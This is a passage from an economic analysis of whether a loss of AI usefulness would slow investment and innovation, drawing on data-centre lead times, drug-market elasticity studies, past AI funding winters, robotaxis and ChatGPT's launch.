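Each tenfold increase in compute scale adds about a year to lead times. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute at a little over $15 billion in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, OpenAI's cluster of chips would be worth $1 trillion by about 2030. Allowing for the longer lead times, Epoch AI puts the date at about 2035 instead.

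The delay is five years, even though $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases away from $15 billion, because delays accumulate. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale, so it adds about four months to the lead time. If the first such increase takes 12 months, the next takes 16, the one after that 20, and so on. The total is a little over nine years, compared with just over five if every increase took 12 months.

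This forecast covers all of a developer's compute. Epoch AI expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because developers could use a larger share of their chips for training.

Epoch AI gives several reasons why the delay might be smaller. Better tests of economic value could let investors judge a model before it has earned anything. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money. A government might pay for a crash programme, and robots might speed up construction. Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size usually takes one to two years. Epoch AI concedes that a tenfold increase might add only four months of delay. On the arithmetic above, that would bring the trillion-dollar cluster forward to about 2032.

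Construction in 2026 has been faster than the essay suggested. Quartz (2026) reported that five data centres of at least one gigawatt were due to open during the year, with xAI aiming to reach that size in Memphis within 12 months. By November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the largest sites were going from empty land to operation in under two years. At $44 billion per gigawatt, these sites cost more than the projects that the essay estimated would take two to three years. The essay gave a date of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, but Epoch AI's later tracking put the opening of its first phase in January 2028.

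The starting point also looks too low. At the same price per gigawatt, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would have cost about $84 billion to build, not $15 billion. Starting from $84 billion would bring the forecast forward by at least two years.

However, construction is only part of the lead time. Epoch AI measures it from the start of building work to the first power and then to one gigawatt, which leaves out the planning before and the training after. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) cites an average wait of four years for power in the United States, although the shell of a data centre takes only 18 to 24 months. Many projects also slip or never start. The data company SynMax counted more than 30 gigawatts announced for 2026 and expected about 10 to arrive. Building data centres faster also doesn't shorten the four or five years that a new chip factory takes, which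 causes the longest delays in Epoch AI's estimate.

### When a loss of usefulness would affect investment

In GATE, a bad year for AI products would barely affect investment if the planner still expected full automation. Investment would fall at once if the planner discovered that automation would stop early, but the planner can only discover this by training a model large enough to pass the point where automation might stop. Until then, the planner keeps investing. In Potlogea and Ho's version, where the planner doubts that full automation is possible, investment starts at around $16 trillion a year.

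Investors who build in steps use product sales to decide whether to expand again, so disappointing sales would delay or prevent the next expansion even if AI's long-run promise were intact. They would see those sales two or three years after committing to a very large data centre. By then, even a cautious investor would have spent most of the money. If an investor spends $1 billion, then $10 billion, then $100 billion, the last step makes up about 90% of the total, and nobody knows whether it has paid off until it is complete. The compute would remain in use, so disappointing sales would mainly affect the next, larger step.

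Anthropic has committed to new spending before its earlier spending has paid off. Forlini reports that contracts worth $417 billion start in 2026 or 2027 and last between one and 20 years, and that another $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity starts between 2028 and 2031. If Claude became much less useful in early 2027, Anthropic would already owe most of this money. It could also keep paying for some time, because the $131 billion it had on hand in October and the $81.3 billion from its share sale would together cover almost half of the $441 billion in commitments it cannot cancel, even without any revenue.

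A contract that Anthropic cannot cancel still depends on Anthropic's ability to pay. If its revenue collapsed and its cash ran out, suppliers would have to renegotiate or find other customers for the chips. This would mostly change who uses the chips already installed and at what price. Suppliers would cut back more on data centres they had not yet begun to build.

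## How strongly does innovation follow demand in other industries?

Economists have measured how innovation responds to demand in several older industries, most thoroughly in medicines. Larger expected markets tend to draw more research and more new products, which economists call the market-size effect.

We can't measure the effect of demand on innovation just by comparing sales with research, because a good new drug creates its own sales. *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues, 2025) describes two further problems. If heart disease happens to be easier to treat than dementia, heart drugs will have both more discoveries and more revenue, even if revenue has no effect on research. And if a laboratory breakthrough comes in the same decade as a rise in demand, the two will seem connected even if they are not. All of these problems apply to AI, where better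 models bring in revenue and revenue pays for better models.

To get around these problems, researchers need a change in demand that is unrelated to research. Demand for medicines changes in this way when populations age or governments change what they pay for, and these changes affect some diseases much more than others.

### Ageing patients and new drugs

Acemoglu and Linn's *Market Size in Innovation* (2004) used the ageing of the American baby boomers to estimate how the potential market for drugs changed between 1970 and 2000. For each of 33 drug categories, Acemoglu and Linn calculated how much people of each age spend. They held that pattern fixed and let only the number and income of people in each age group change. Suppose people in their fifties each spend $100 a year on a category and people in their twenties each spend $10. If the country gains a million people in their fifties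 and loses a million in their twenties, the potential market grows by $90 million a year, even though no drug has improved.

In simplified form, they estimated

log N = α × log M + (usual level for that category) + (effect of that five-year period)

Here N is the number of new drugs that the US regulator approved in a category, M is the potential market, and α is the elasticity. A 1% larger potential market was associated with about 6% more new drugs, including generics, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. Excluding generics, the increase was about 4%, and for drugs with an entirely new active ingredient it was 4% to 6%.

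These figures changed considerably before publication. Acemoglu and Linn's October 2003 draft gave 4% to 6% for all new drugs, including generics. By January 2004, their figures were 7% to 10% for all drugs and about 5% without generics. The published estimates are also somewhat fragile, since they lose statistical significance if antibiotics are left out.

An elasticity of 4 means that if the potential market, the one that ageing and income alone would have produced, were 10% smaller, it would lose about 40% of its new drugs. In a second dataset, actual drug use grew by about 4% for every 1% of growth in the potential market, perhaps partly because the new drugs themselves attracted patients. Measured against the actual market, the elasticity is therefore close to 1. Filson and colleagues put it between 1 and 1.5.

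The last term in the equation removes anything that affected all drugs in the same five years, including any effect of growth in the total market for medicines, so α measures how far research moves from one disease to another. When Acemoglu and Linn dropped that term, the elasticity with respect to the potential market fell to 0.22 for non-generic drugs and 0.41 for new active ingredients. They warn that total research may respond quite differently from the division of research among diseases, though the lower figures also reflect everything else that changed over those thirty years.

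Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much lower figure with a similar method. They counted new active ingredients launched in 14 countries and used deaths from each group of diseases, population and national income to isolate changes in demand. Their preferred elasticity is 0.23, which means it takes about $2.5 billion of extra revenue to bring one more new drug to market. They consider this plausible because a drug cost $800 million to $1 billion to develop at the time, and making and distributing it took about half of its revenue.

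Research spending could rise in proportion to revenue even with an elasticity of 0.23 for new drugs. At that elasticity, doubling revenue raises the number of new drugs by only 17%, so revenue per drug rises by about 70%. In the model that Dubois and colleagues use, companies keep entering the market until there is no profit left, so they must be spending the extra money on developing each drug. They may be duplicating one another's work, running larger trials or pursuing harder targets because the easy ones are taken. For AI, we would likewise need to distinguish how investment responds from how progress responds.

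### When governments change the market

Medicare Part D, a US programme that subsidises prescription drugs for elderly and disabled people, became law in December 2003 and began paying in January 2006. It greatly enlarged the market for Alzheimer's drugs, for example, but barely changed the market for contraceptives. *Market size and innovation* (Blume-Kohout and Sood, 2013) compared drug classes that Medicare patients use heavily with classes that they rarely use. Filson and colleagues report that the number of drugs entering the first stage of human trials rose to 26% above the earlier trend in 2004–2005 and 51% above it by 2008–2010. The elasticity of new drug launches with respect to market size was 2.8.

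Companies evidently acted on expected demand, since the break in the trend came within months of the law and about two years before the programme paid for anything. But part of the response was a shift of research away from drugs that Medicare patients used less. An earlier version of the study, Blume-Kohout and Sood's *The Impact of Medicare Part D on Pharmaceutical R&D* (2008), found that late-stage trials fell below trend in drug classes where Medicare patients filled 20% of prescriptions or fewer. Inflation-adjusted research spending by the 108 companies in that version hardly grew between 2003 and 2005. *Pharmaceutical Innovation and Drug Policy*, which compares the drug industry with other industries, likewise finds no clear change in relative innovation for 2002 to 2005, but a rise for 2004 to 2007. The total amount of research seems to have responded eventually, but more slowly than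 its distribution across drug classes.

The programme also had little effect on basic science. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), in *Market Size and Research*, compared diseases with different levels of exposure to Part D. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure raised drug development by about 20%, but scientific publications by only 7%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The only clear increase in publications was among scientists employed by companies. The paper also cites Dranove and others, who found that the additional trials were mostly of less novel drugs.

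Vaccines show the same pattern. In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, Finkelstein studied policies that encouraged vaccination, such as a 1991 recommendation that all American infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine. Clinical trials of new vaccines against the affected diseases rose 2.5-fold. *Health Policy and Technological Change*, an earlier draft of this research, estimates that each extra dollar of annual revenue brought 5 to 6 cents of investment in developing the vaccine, but reports no detectable response at earlier stages of research. Finkelstein's explanation is that companies had feasible products "on the shelf" and began testing them once the market was large enough.

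Elasticities are hard to calculate from the vaccine studies because hepatitis B vaccination went from almost nothing to 90% of infants in a decade, and a percentage change from zero is infinite. An alternative formula divides each change by the average of its starting and final values. Filson and colleagues show that this formula gives an elasticity of 0.44 for hepatitis B and 14.33 for influenza. Revenue from generative AI also started from almost nothing, so elasticities calculated from its early years would be just as unreliable.

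### Why the estimates differ

Filson and colleagues conclude that a 1% rise in US revenue typically increases drug innovation by 0.25% to 1.5% in the long run. They draw on studies of real markets and on three computer models in which simulated companies decide which drugs are worth developing: Abbott and Vernon (2007), Filson (2012) and the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2021).

| Study | Source of the change in demand | What it counts | Elasticity |
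|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Linn | Ageing in the United States | New drugs approved | 1 to 1.5 |
| Dubois and colleagues | Deaths, population and income in 14 countries | New active ingredients | 0.23 to 0.58 |
| Blume-Kohout and Sood | Medicare Part D | New drugs launched within a few years | 2.8 |
| Abbott and Vernon | Simulated price cuts | Drugs entering human trials | 0.6 for small cuts, 1.4 for large ones |
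| Filson | Simulated changes in the market | New drugs over several decades | About 1 |
| CBO | Simulated fall in profits | New drugs in the third decade | At least 0.45 |

Some of the spread comes from what each study counts as revenue. Dubois and colleagues used worldwide revenue, but drugs earn much higher margins in the United States, which accounts for about 40% of sales. If revenue elsewhere had no influence on research, the elasticity for US revenue would be 0.23 ÷ 0.4, or about 0.58. They also had to extrapolate at least nine of the twenty years of revenue for each drug, which may have pushed their estimate towards zero.

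The response to demand also depends on how much time has passed. In Filson's model, removing price controls everywhere almost triples the number of research programmes at first, but in the long run the number is only about 50% higher than before. Many companies enter early, and many later ones stay out because they see how crowded the market will be. The short-run elasticity is about four times the long-run one, so Filson and colleagues give less weight to the elasticity of 2.8 from Medicare Part D. With smoking, by contrast, habits make the long-run response larger than the short-run one.

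Large price cuts also reduce research more per dollar than small ones. In Abbott and Vernon's model, most drugs remain worth developing after a small price cut. If prices fall to the cost of production, which is a cut of less than 100%, profit disappears and so does research. A price rise of the same size would have a smaller effect. In Filson's model, price controls can end research on diseases with few patients, because few companies work on them even without controls.

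The range of 0.25 to 1.5 is a judgement that critics could reasonably dispute. One of the models behind it is Filson's own, and Filson and colleagues adjust the CBO's figure upwards because, they argue, the CBO's model leaves out the effect on early research. In the CBO's model, an 18% fall in expected profits leads to 8% fewer new drugs by the third decade.

### Energy prices and patents

When energy prices rise, machines that save energy become more useful to their owners, so energy prices offer another test of how inventors respond to usefulness. Acemoglu and Linn mention the example of air conditioners sold at Sears, the American department store. Between 1960 and 1980, the air conditioners became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. In the 1980s, after energy prices had risen, they became much more efficient, while their cost changed little.

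Ley, Stucki and Woerter used patents from 18 rich countries over 30 years to estimate how energy prices affect green innovation. Industries whose energy prices had been 10% higher on average over the previous five years produced 3.4% more green innovations. The effect was stronger when they allowed more time between the price change and the innovation. The ratio of green to other innovations rose by 4.8%, more than green innovation itself, which suggests that some of the additional green innovation replaced other innovation.

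Dugoua and Gerarden (2023), in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, studied individual inventors of technologies for generating electricity. They estimate that raising the price of natural gas by the cost of the climate damage it causes would increase clean patenting by about a third. Very few of the inventors had patents in both clean and fossil-fuel technology, so most can't easily switch from one to the other when demand shifts.

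### Demand-pull and technology-push

Jacob Schmookler's *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) made the classic case that demand drives invention. Schmookler observed that patents for capital goods, such as machinery, tended to rise and fall after the output of those goods did, and concluded that inventors mostly follow the market. This view became known as demand-pull. The opposing view, technology-push, holds that science advances largely for its own reasons and determines what anyone can invent. Acemoglu and Linn cite early computing as an example of technology-push, since engineers made important advances while leading figures in the field expected the whole United States to need only a handful of computers.

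According to *Determinants of Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Rake, 2012), David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg objected in 1979 that the studies behind demand-pull rarely defined demand clearly and neglected the state of science. Frederic Scherer repeated Schmookler's analysis in 1982 and still found a link between demand and patents, though a weaker one. In 1990 Alfred Kleinknecht and Bart Verspagen argued that demand and innovation probably drive each other. By 1994 Christopher Freeman described the controversy as settled, with both sides partly right.

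Later statistical work supports Freeman. Rake found that both market size and the growth of relevant scientific knowledge predict the number of new drugs. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) found that US energy patents between 1970 and 1994 responded to both energy prices and the quality of existing knowledge.

The pattern Vivien Walsh found in the chemical industry, which Rake also describes, may be the closest match to AI. Major inventions arrived largely independently of demand and created their own markets, which then drew in a growing number of smaller improvements. ChatGPT looks similar, since it largely created its own market. If AI follows this pattern, demand matters more now than it did in 2020, but mainly for refining and extending existing methods. A fall in demand might then do little to prevent the next fundamental advance, unless that advance requires a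 lot of expensive compute.

### Do these figures apply to AI?

An important similarity between drug companies and AI developers is that their products cost little to supply compared with what customers pay, so profit before research rises and falls roughly in line with revenue. Serving customers cost Anthropic only about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Most of the differences between the industries affect how strongly research would respond to changes in demand.

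AI development would probably respond to demand faster than drug development does. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, whereas a leading AI model loses most of its market share within a year. AI developers therefore learn quickly what customers think and can change their plans, although data centres and long leases slow them down. The long-run response wouldn't necessarily be larger, but more of it would appear within the next few years.

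AI developers also depend heavily on outside capital. Filson and colleagues explain why this matters with a simple model based on work by the economist William Nordhaus. A company chooses its research spending, I, so that

p′(I) × π ÷ (1 + r) = φ′(I)

On the left, p′(I) is how much one more dollar of research raises the chance of success, π is the profit that success would bring, and r is the discount rate. On the right, φ′(I) is the full cost of that dollar, including the cost of raising it. When π falls, the company cuts research until the two sides are equal again. This is the signal channel from the previous section. A fall in current profit can also raise φ′(I), because the company has to replace its own cash with more expensive outside money. This is the cash channel. Disappointing products could affect an AI start-up through both channels at once, though the cash channel would take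 longer to affect a company with as much cash in reserve as Anthropic.

Other differences point to a weaker response. AI is a general-purpose technology that many industries can use for many kinds of work. If AI disappointed lawyers, its developers could concentrate on programmers, and most improvements to the underlying model would still serve both. The higher estimates from medicine largely measure such shifts, from one disease to another, so they are weak evidence about whether investors would move money out of AI altogether.

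The market that investors expect is also far larger than the present one. Forecast spending by the main data-centre builders in 2026 is about seven times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Drug companies can forecast the number of 70-year-olds in 2040 quite well, but AI investors cannot forecast their market as well and may treat a bad year as a delay. If revenue fell by 10% and investors lowered their long-run expectations by only 2%, an elasticity between 0.25 and 1.5 would imply a 0.5% to 3% fall in innovation. But a small disappointment could also cause a large fall in innovation if it convinced investors that the large market would never arrive.

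Rivalry may also keep companies spending when returns fall. In Filson's model, companies protected from new competitors earn more than they need to justify their research, so a small loss of revenue may not change their plans. The leading AI developers have some of this protection because few others can afford to train a frontier model, but their heavy spending leaves them with much smaller profits than a protected drug company would have.

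The range of 0.25 to 1.5 from other industries could also be used for the long-run response of AI innovation to expected revenue. The lower part of that range, up to about 1, seems more likely for AI as a whole, because shifts in research between diseases inflate some of the higher estimates. Across the full range, if expected revenue fell by half and stayed there, innovation would end up 16% to 65% lower than otherwise.

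The effect of usefulness on innovation is even more uncertain, because nobody knows how strongly revenue responds to usefulness. The elasticity of revenue to usefulness was 1.0 in the original illustration and 0.1 in the calculation based on token prices. Multiplying those values by the range from medicine gives an elasticity of innovation to usefulness between 0.025 and 1.5, so a 10% loss of usefulness would reduce innovation by between 0.25% and 15%.

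## What happened when AI disappointed its funders in the past?

The estimates from medicine and energy come from industries whose products already worked. AI has a history of products that didn't work well enough, and its funders have withdrawn support several times, in periods researchers call "AI winters". The usual list has two long ones, from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 into the 1990s, as well as shorter setbacks such as the end of most American research on machine translation after 1966. If funding depends on usefulness, these episodes should provide evidence of it. But the funders often had other reasons to cut, and few accounts record how large the cuts were.

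### Machine translation

In the 1950s, researchers hoped to build a program that would translate Russian technical papers into English as good as an American scientist's. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that produced clear English from a narrow set of prepared sentences. The US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) then paid for about a decade of research. In 1964, after little progress, they had the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess the field.

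The committee judged the research by its practical value. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) describes a test in which people read Russian physics papers 21% more slowly in raw machine translation than in human translation, with 29% lower comprehension. Machine translation corrected by people cost the Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for its own translators and $33 for outside contractors. A government service that used freelancers charged $16 per 1,000 English words. The Air Force's machine-translated documents took 109 days on average, while the freelancers guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. There was also no shortage of translators to solve, since the US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 looking for work and no requests for a full-time one.

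Yearly spending records exist for few AI winters, but ALPAC listed the government's grants. The table shows the two largest sources of funding, in millions of dollars. The NSF figures are totals of individual grants by date, and the Air Force figures are by fiscal year.

| Year | US Air Force | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| 1960 | 1.40 | 0.41 |
| 1961 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 1962 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
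| 1963 | 0.60 | 1.21 |
| 1964 | 2.05 | 1.51 |

The funders reacted differently to the same poor results. The Air Force cut its spending by almost two thirds between 1959 and 1962. The CIA's last grant to Georgetown ran out in March 1963, soon after the project tried to produce useful translations and found that people still had to correct them. The NSF more than tripled its grants between 1960 and 1964. In 1964, ten years after the Georgetown demonstration, the Air Force and the NSF together spent more than in any earlier year.

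These figures are only a rough guide to research spending. In *ALPAC*, a history of the report, Hutchins (1996) suggests that up to two thirds of the Air Force's money may have gone on computer equipment. He puts actual spending on American machine translation research at $12 million to $13 million, well below the report's total of almost $20 million.

According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Some projects had already stopped, including Harvard's in 1964. A few continued after the report, including one at the University of Texas that lasted until 1975, but Nelson (1967) could name only a small number of American institutions that still had projects.

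The cut went further than the committee had intended. ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, recommended that the government spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. That was more than the yearly average spent on machine translation over the previous decade. He did so out of fear that the report by itself would end support for the whole area. Hutchins recalls that for years afterwards researchers found an interest in machine translation almost shameful. ALPAC had considered only the US government's need for translations from Russian, but many people concluded that machine translation was hopeless for everyone.

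### The Lighthill report

British AI research depended on funding from the Science Research Council, a government body. In 1972 the council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to survey it. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The survey, published with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), divides AI into advanced automation (category A), the use of computers to study the brain (C), and the building of robots (B), which was supposed to connect the other two. Lighthill saw respectable progress in A and C, although both had often fallen short of expectations, and speech recognition and machine translation had been very disappointing. Category B had disappointed people even more, and Lighthill doubted that there were good reasons to fund it.

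According to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), funding for basic AI research in Britain quickly dried up. The loss of confidence lasted almost a decade. The next large effort was the Alvey Programme, a government information technology scheme that began in 1983. The AI department at Edinburgh University, Britain's leading centre, then grew from 4 academic staff to 15, according to *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007).

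Low usefulness was probably not the main cause. Howe, who led the department for almost twenty years, writes that the SRC commissioned the survey after learning how badly Edinburgh's senior researchers were getting on with one another. Edinburgh and Sussex also wanted expensive American computers, and Bushell thinks the SRC was worried about the cost. Bushell adds that, according to the historian Jon Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), the SRC made it very clear to Lighthill what it expected the survey to find. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a historian's column in Communications of the ACM, argues that the SRC commissioned the survey specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's Edinburgh laboratory. If so, the SRC had largely made its decision before Lighthill judged how useful the work was.

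The recovery in funding is better evidence that investment depends on how useful AI seems. Howe attributes the recovery to the growing number of AI programs that did practical work, especially expert systems, which apply a specialist's knowledge as written rules.

### The American defence cuts

The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford, without competitive review or a commitment to deliver results. The National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* reports that for the first 10 to 15 years, leading researchers felt almost no pressure to produce applications. But researchers made enormous promises, such as the 1960 prediction by Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, that machines would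 be able to do any job in an organisation in much less than 25 years.

Historians disagree about why ARPA became less generous in the 1970s. Technology's Stories gives the familiar explanation that ARPA began to cut funding because AI's pioneers had not delivered the machines they promised. A column in Communications of the ACM instead points to a law. Congress had grown worried during the Vietnam War about the military's influence on universities, and it barred the agency from funding research without a direct military purpose. The column dates the law to 1973, while Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* places it in legislation for 1970. Telepolis also reports that Congress later softened and even repealed the restriction, but the pressure for applied research remained. The law would have affected basic research even if AI had been doing well.

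The agency's programme on speech is a clearer test, because it was meant to produce a working system. From 1971 ARPA spent $3 million a year for five years on programs to understand continuous speech, and planned to continue for another five. The target was to recognise 1,000 words from a small group of speakers, with little background noise. Carnegie Mellon University's HARPY system came closest and may have exceeded the target. But nobody had fully settled beforehand how to test the systems, and some of the agency's managers believed that the programme had failed. The agency cancelled the second five years and did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984. A dispute over how to measure usefulness may therefore have cost the field $15 million.

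The field as a whole kept growing in these years. A column in Communications of the ACM measures this by the membership of SIGART, the main American association for people interested in AI, which had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership grew about 23% a year during what was supposedly the worst of the winter, compared with about 19% a year before it. About ten people had attended the field's founding workshop in 1956, and nearly 1,000 registered for its international conference in 1977. The column's explanation is that the cuts fell mostly on a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs. However, joining an association costs very little, so these figures are better evidence that interest survived than of how much research people could afford to do.

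### Expert systems and Lisp machines

The boom of the 1980s was more commercial. Companies bought expert systems for tasks such as diagnosing faults, and many ran them on Lisp machines, computers designed for Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used. In 1984 Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, who had worked in AI through the 1970s, warned businesses that disappointment would follow. They described a chain reaction in which pessimism would spread from researchers to the press, funders would make severe cuts, and serious research would end. The industry began to collapse in 1987.

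Around 1985, some market researchers forecast that AI sales would reach $4 billion a year by 1990, but estimates for 1990 were in the hundreds of millions, according to a July 1990 *Wall Street Journal* report that Lam cites in *Comments on Martin Lam's Article* (Sparck Jones and Lam). Expectations this high can cause a bust even if customers don't spend any less, because a business that has hired and borrowed for $4 billion of sales is in serious trouble at $800 million, even if that is more than it has ever sold before.

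People had to write and update the rules in expert systems by hand, and the programs often failed on cases that the rules didn't cover. Even so, Howe notes that the technology ended up inside many ordinary products, mostly without their users knowing. The problem for Lisp machines was that by 1987, general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun could run Lisp well for much less money. The makers of Lisp machines lost their customers even though Lisp programs were as useful as before, so their collapse is weak evidence about demand for AI.

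### What happened to the research

Funders had the most power to stop research that needed a large team and expensive machines. By 1973, the year Lighthill's survey came out, Edinburgh's robot Freddy II could assemble objects from a heap of parts. The university's AI department then concentrated on automated reasoning, computer models of thinking, and children's learning. Funding was scarce that decade, but David Warren developed Edinburgh Prolog, a programming language that needed far less money than a robot and strongly influenced Japan's national computing project of the 1980s.

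Other countries and companies continued some of the research that the US government had dropped. Machine translation, dropped in the 1960s, continued in Europe and Japan, and the German company Siemens paid to revive the Texas project in 1978. IBM and other companies continued to work on speech recognition after DARPA stopped in the 1970s. IBM's researchers used statistics to estimate from large amounts of recorded speech which words were most likely. Around 1990 they helped to revive machine translation by applying similar methods to the English and French records of the Canadian parliament.

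Neural networks, the method behind today's language models, also survived a long period out of favour. They are programs made of many simple units, and the connections between the units adjust as the program learns from examples. Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised the early versions in 1969, and most leading American laboratories preferred programs that followed logical rules, but a few researchers kept working on neural networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised an efficient method for training networks with several layers, and developers still use that method.

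The cuts may still have done harm. Lam observes that nobody can test whether AI would have thrived without Lighthill's report. People also remember the lines of research that survived, since a project that ended in 1974 and never resumed leaves little trace. Another reason for AI's slow progress, according to Karen Sparck Jones, is that few people worked on it. Around 1990, Cambridge had about 25 times as many graduate students in biology as in AI.

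Computers improved throughout the winters because other customers paid for them. ALPAC noted in 1966 that the computer industry was developing its machines with its own money, and that spending on language processing had played only a minor part. Other customers were still funding the hardware that AI used decades later. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton used two graphics cards made for video games to train the neural network that set off the present AI boom. Gamers had paid for the development of these chips, which happened to suit neural networks because they do many simple calculations at once. AI researchers could lose their funding for ten years and return to computers that were many times faster.

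A slump today would probably slow the improvement of chips more than past AI winters did. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, earned about ten times as much from data centres as from gaming. If spending on AI collapsed, the company would lose most of its revenue, and sales to gamers could not fund chip development on the present scale. Chips would still improve, but the history of the winters understates how much a funding collapse could now slow progress.

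### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a more recent case, funded by private companies. In the late 2010s, several companies expected robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, to spread to many cities within a few years. Investment peaked around 2021. In October 2022, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the developer they both backed. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and said that profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off. It shifted its work to driver assistance, which it could sell much sooner.

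General Motors kept its robotaxi company, Cruise, for two more years. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It cited the time and money needed to expand, as well as growing competition.

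The competition came mainly from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. By late 2024 Waymo was providing more than 150,000 paid rides a week. It raised $5.6 billion that October and another $16 billion in February 2026, when investors valued it at $126 billion.

Ford's decision fits the view that investment follows expected usefulness, since driverless cars had not become worse but were expected to take longer to become profitable. General Motors gave up while a competitor was proving that robotaxis could work, which is closer to one chatbot losing to another than to customers losing interest in AI. The technology survived largely because Alphabet could pay for years of losses from its advertising income and kept believing in the product. If Alphabet had reached the same conclusion as Ford in 2022, progress on robotaxis in the United States would probably have slowed much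 more.

### How far the past resembles the present

Early AI was so vulnerable for three reasons, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. A few well-connected laboratories did most of the work, they needed large and expensive computers, and they had almost nothing to sell. The third reason no longer applies, since OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $105 billion by August 2026. Nearly all of the money for American research on machine translation came from three government agencies, so a single committee could end most of that research. Today's customers could not all be persuaded to leave at once in this way, and most of them can check for themselves whether AI helps with their work.

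The first two reasons still apply. Five companies account for most of the spending on data centres, and their managers read the same news and watch one another. If a few of them began to doubt that AI would be profitable, they could cut more spending in one quarter than all of AI's funders spent in the 1970s.

The early funders were also patient, partly because they did not need their money back. The American agencies paid for machine translation for about ten years before they asked ALPAC to assess it, and ARPA supported its favoured laboratories for at least as long before demanding applications. They clearly cared little about present usefulness as long as they expected the research to become useful later. Today's investors have similar hopes, but many have borrowed to invest, and lenders expect payment on fixed dates. These investors might therefore lose patience sooner, although a company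 with a profitable older business can wait, as Alphabet did with Waymo.

We can't get a useful elasticity from these episodes. DARPA's spending on speech fell from $3 million a year to almost nothing, but nobody knows by what percentage the agency's estimate of usefulness had fallen. Support often continued, or even grew, through years of poor results and then stopped within a year or two. Where support returned, the recovery took about eight years for speech recognition in the United States, ten for AI research in Britain and twenty for American machine translation.

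## Did making language models easier to use speed up AI development?

In the AI winters, funders cut back after losing confidence in AI. Confidence rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Some OpenAI employees had bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

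OpenAI (2022) built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year, and developers were already paying to use similar models. The biggest change was in how useful people thought AI was. ChatGPT is therefore the clearest test of whether a jump in perceived usefulness can speed up AI development when capability has changed little.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned only to predict how a text continues. It could translate or write code if the user wrote a text that would naturally continue with a translation or a program, but plain requests often failed. Someone who typed "Write a polite letter to my landlord" might get a list of further writing exercises, because the sentence could have come from a textbook.

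OpenAI taught its models to follow requests with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings train the model. For ChatGPT, people first wrote example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. The model then wrote several replies to the same message, and people ranked them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every reply a score, r. In the standard version of the method, the scores predict people's choices like this:

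probability that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when one score is a point higher. Finally, the language model writes many new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Nobody has to read all of these replies, so a limited number of human judgements can guide a lot of training.

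*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained in this way. People preferred its replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given examples to follow. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, so a model can evidently become much more useful without becoming larger.

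InstructGPT was also trained with RLHF but attracted little public attention, so RLHF alone can't explain ChatGPT's success. ChatGPT was also free to use through a simple chat page. That wasn't enough by itself either, because Meta had opened a free chat page for its BlenderBot 3 chatbot in the United States in August 2022, and it never became popular. Good replies and an easy interface probably both mattered. Both also made AI more useful in practice, so ChatGPT increased AI's actual usefulness as well as its perceived usefulness.

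### A dispute over $10 billion

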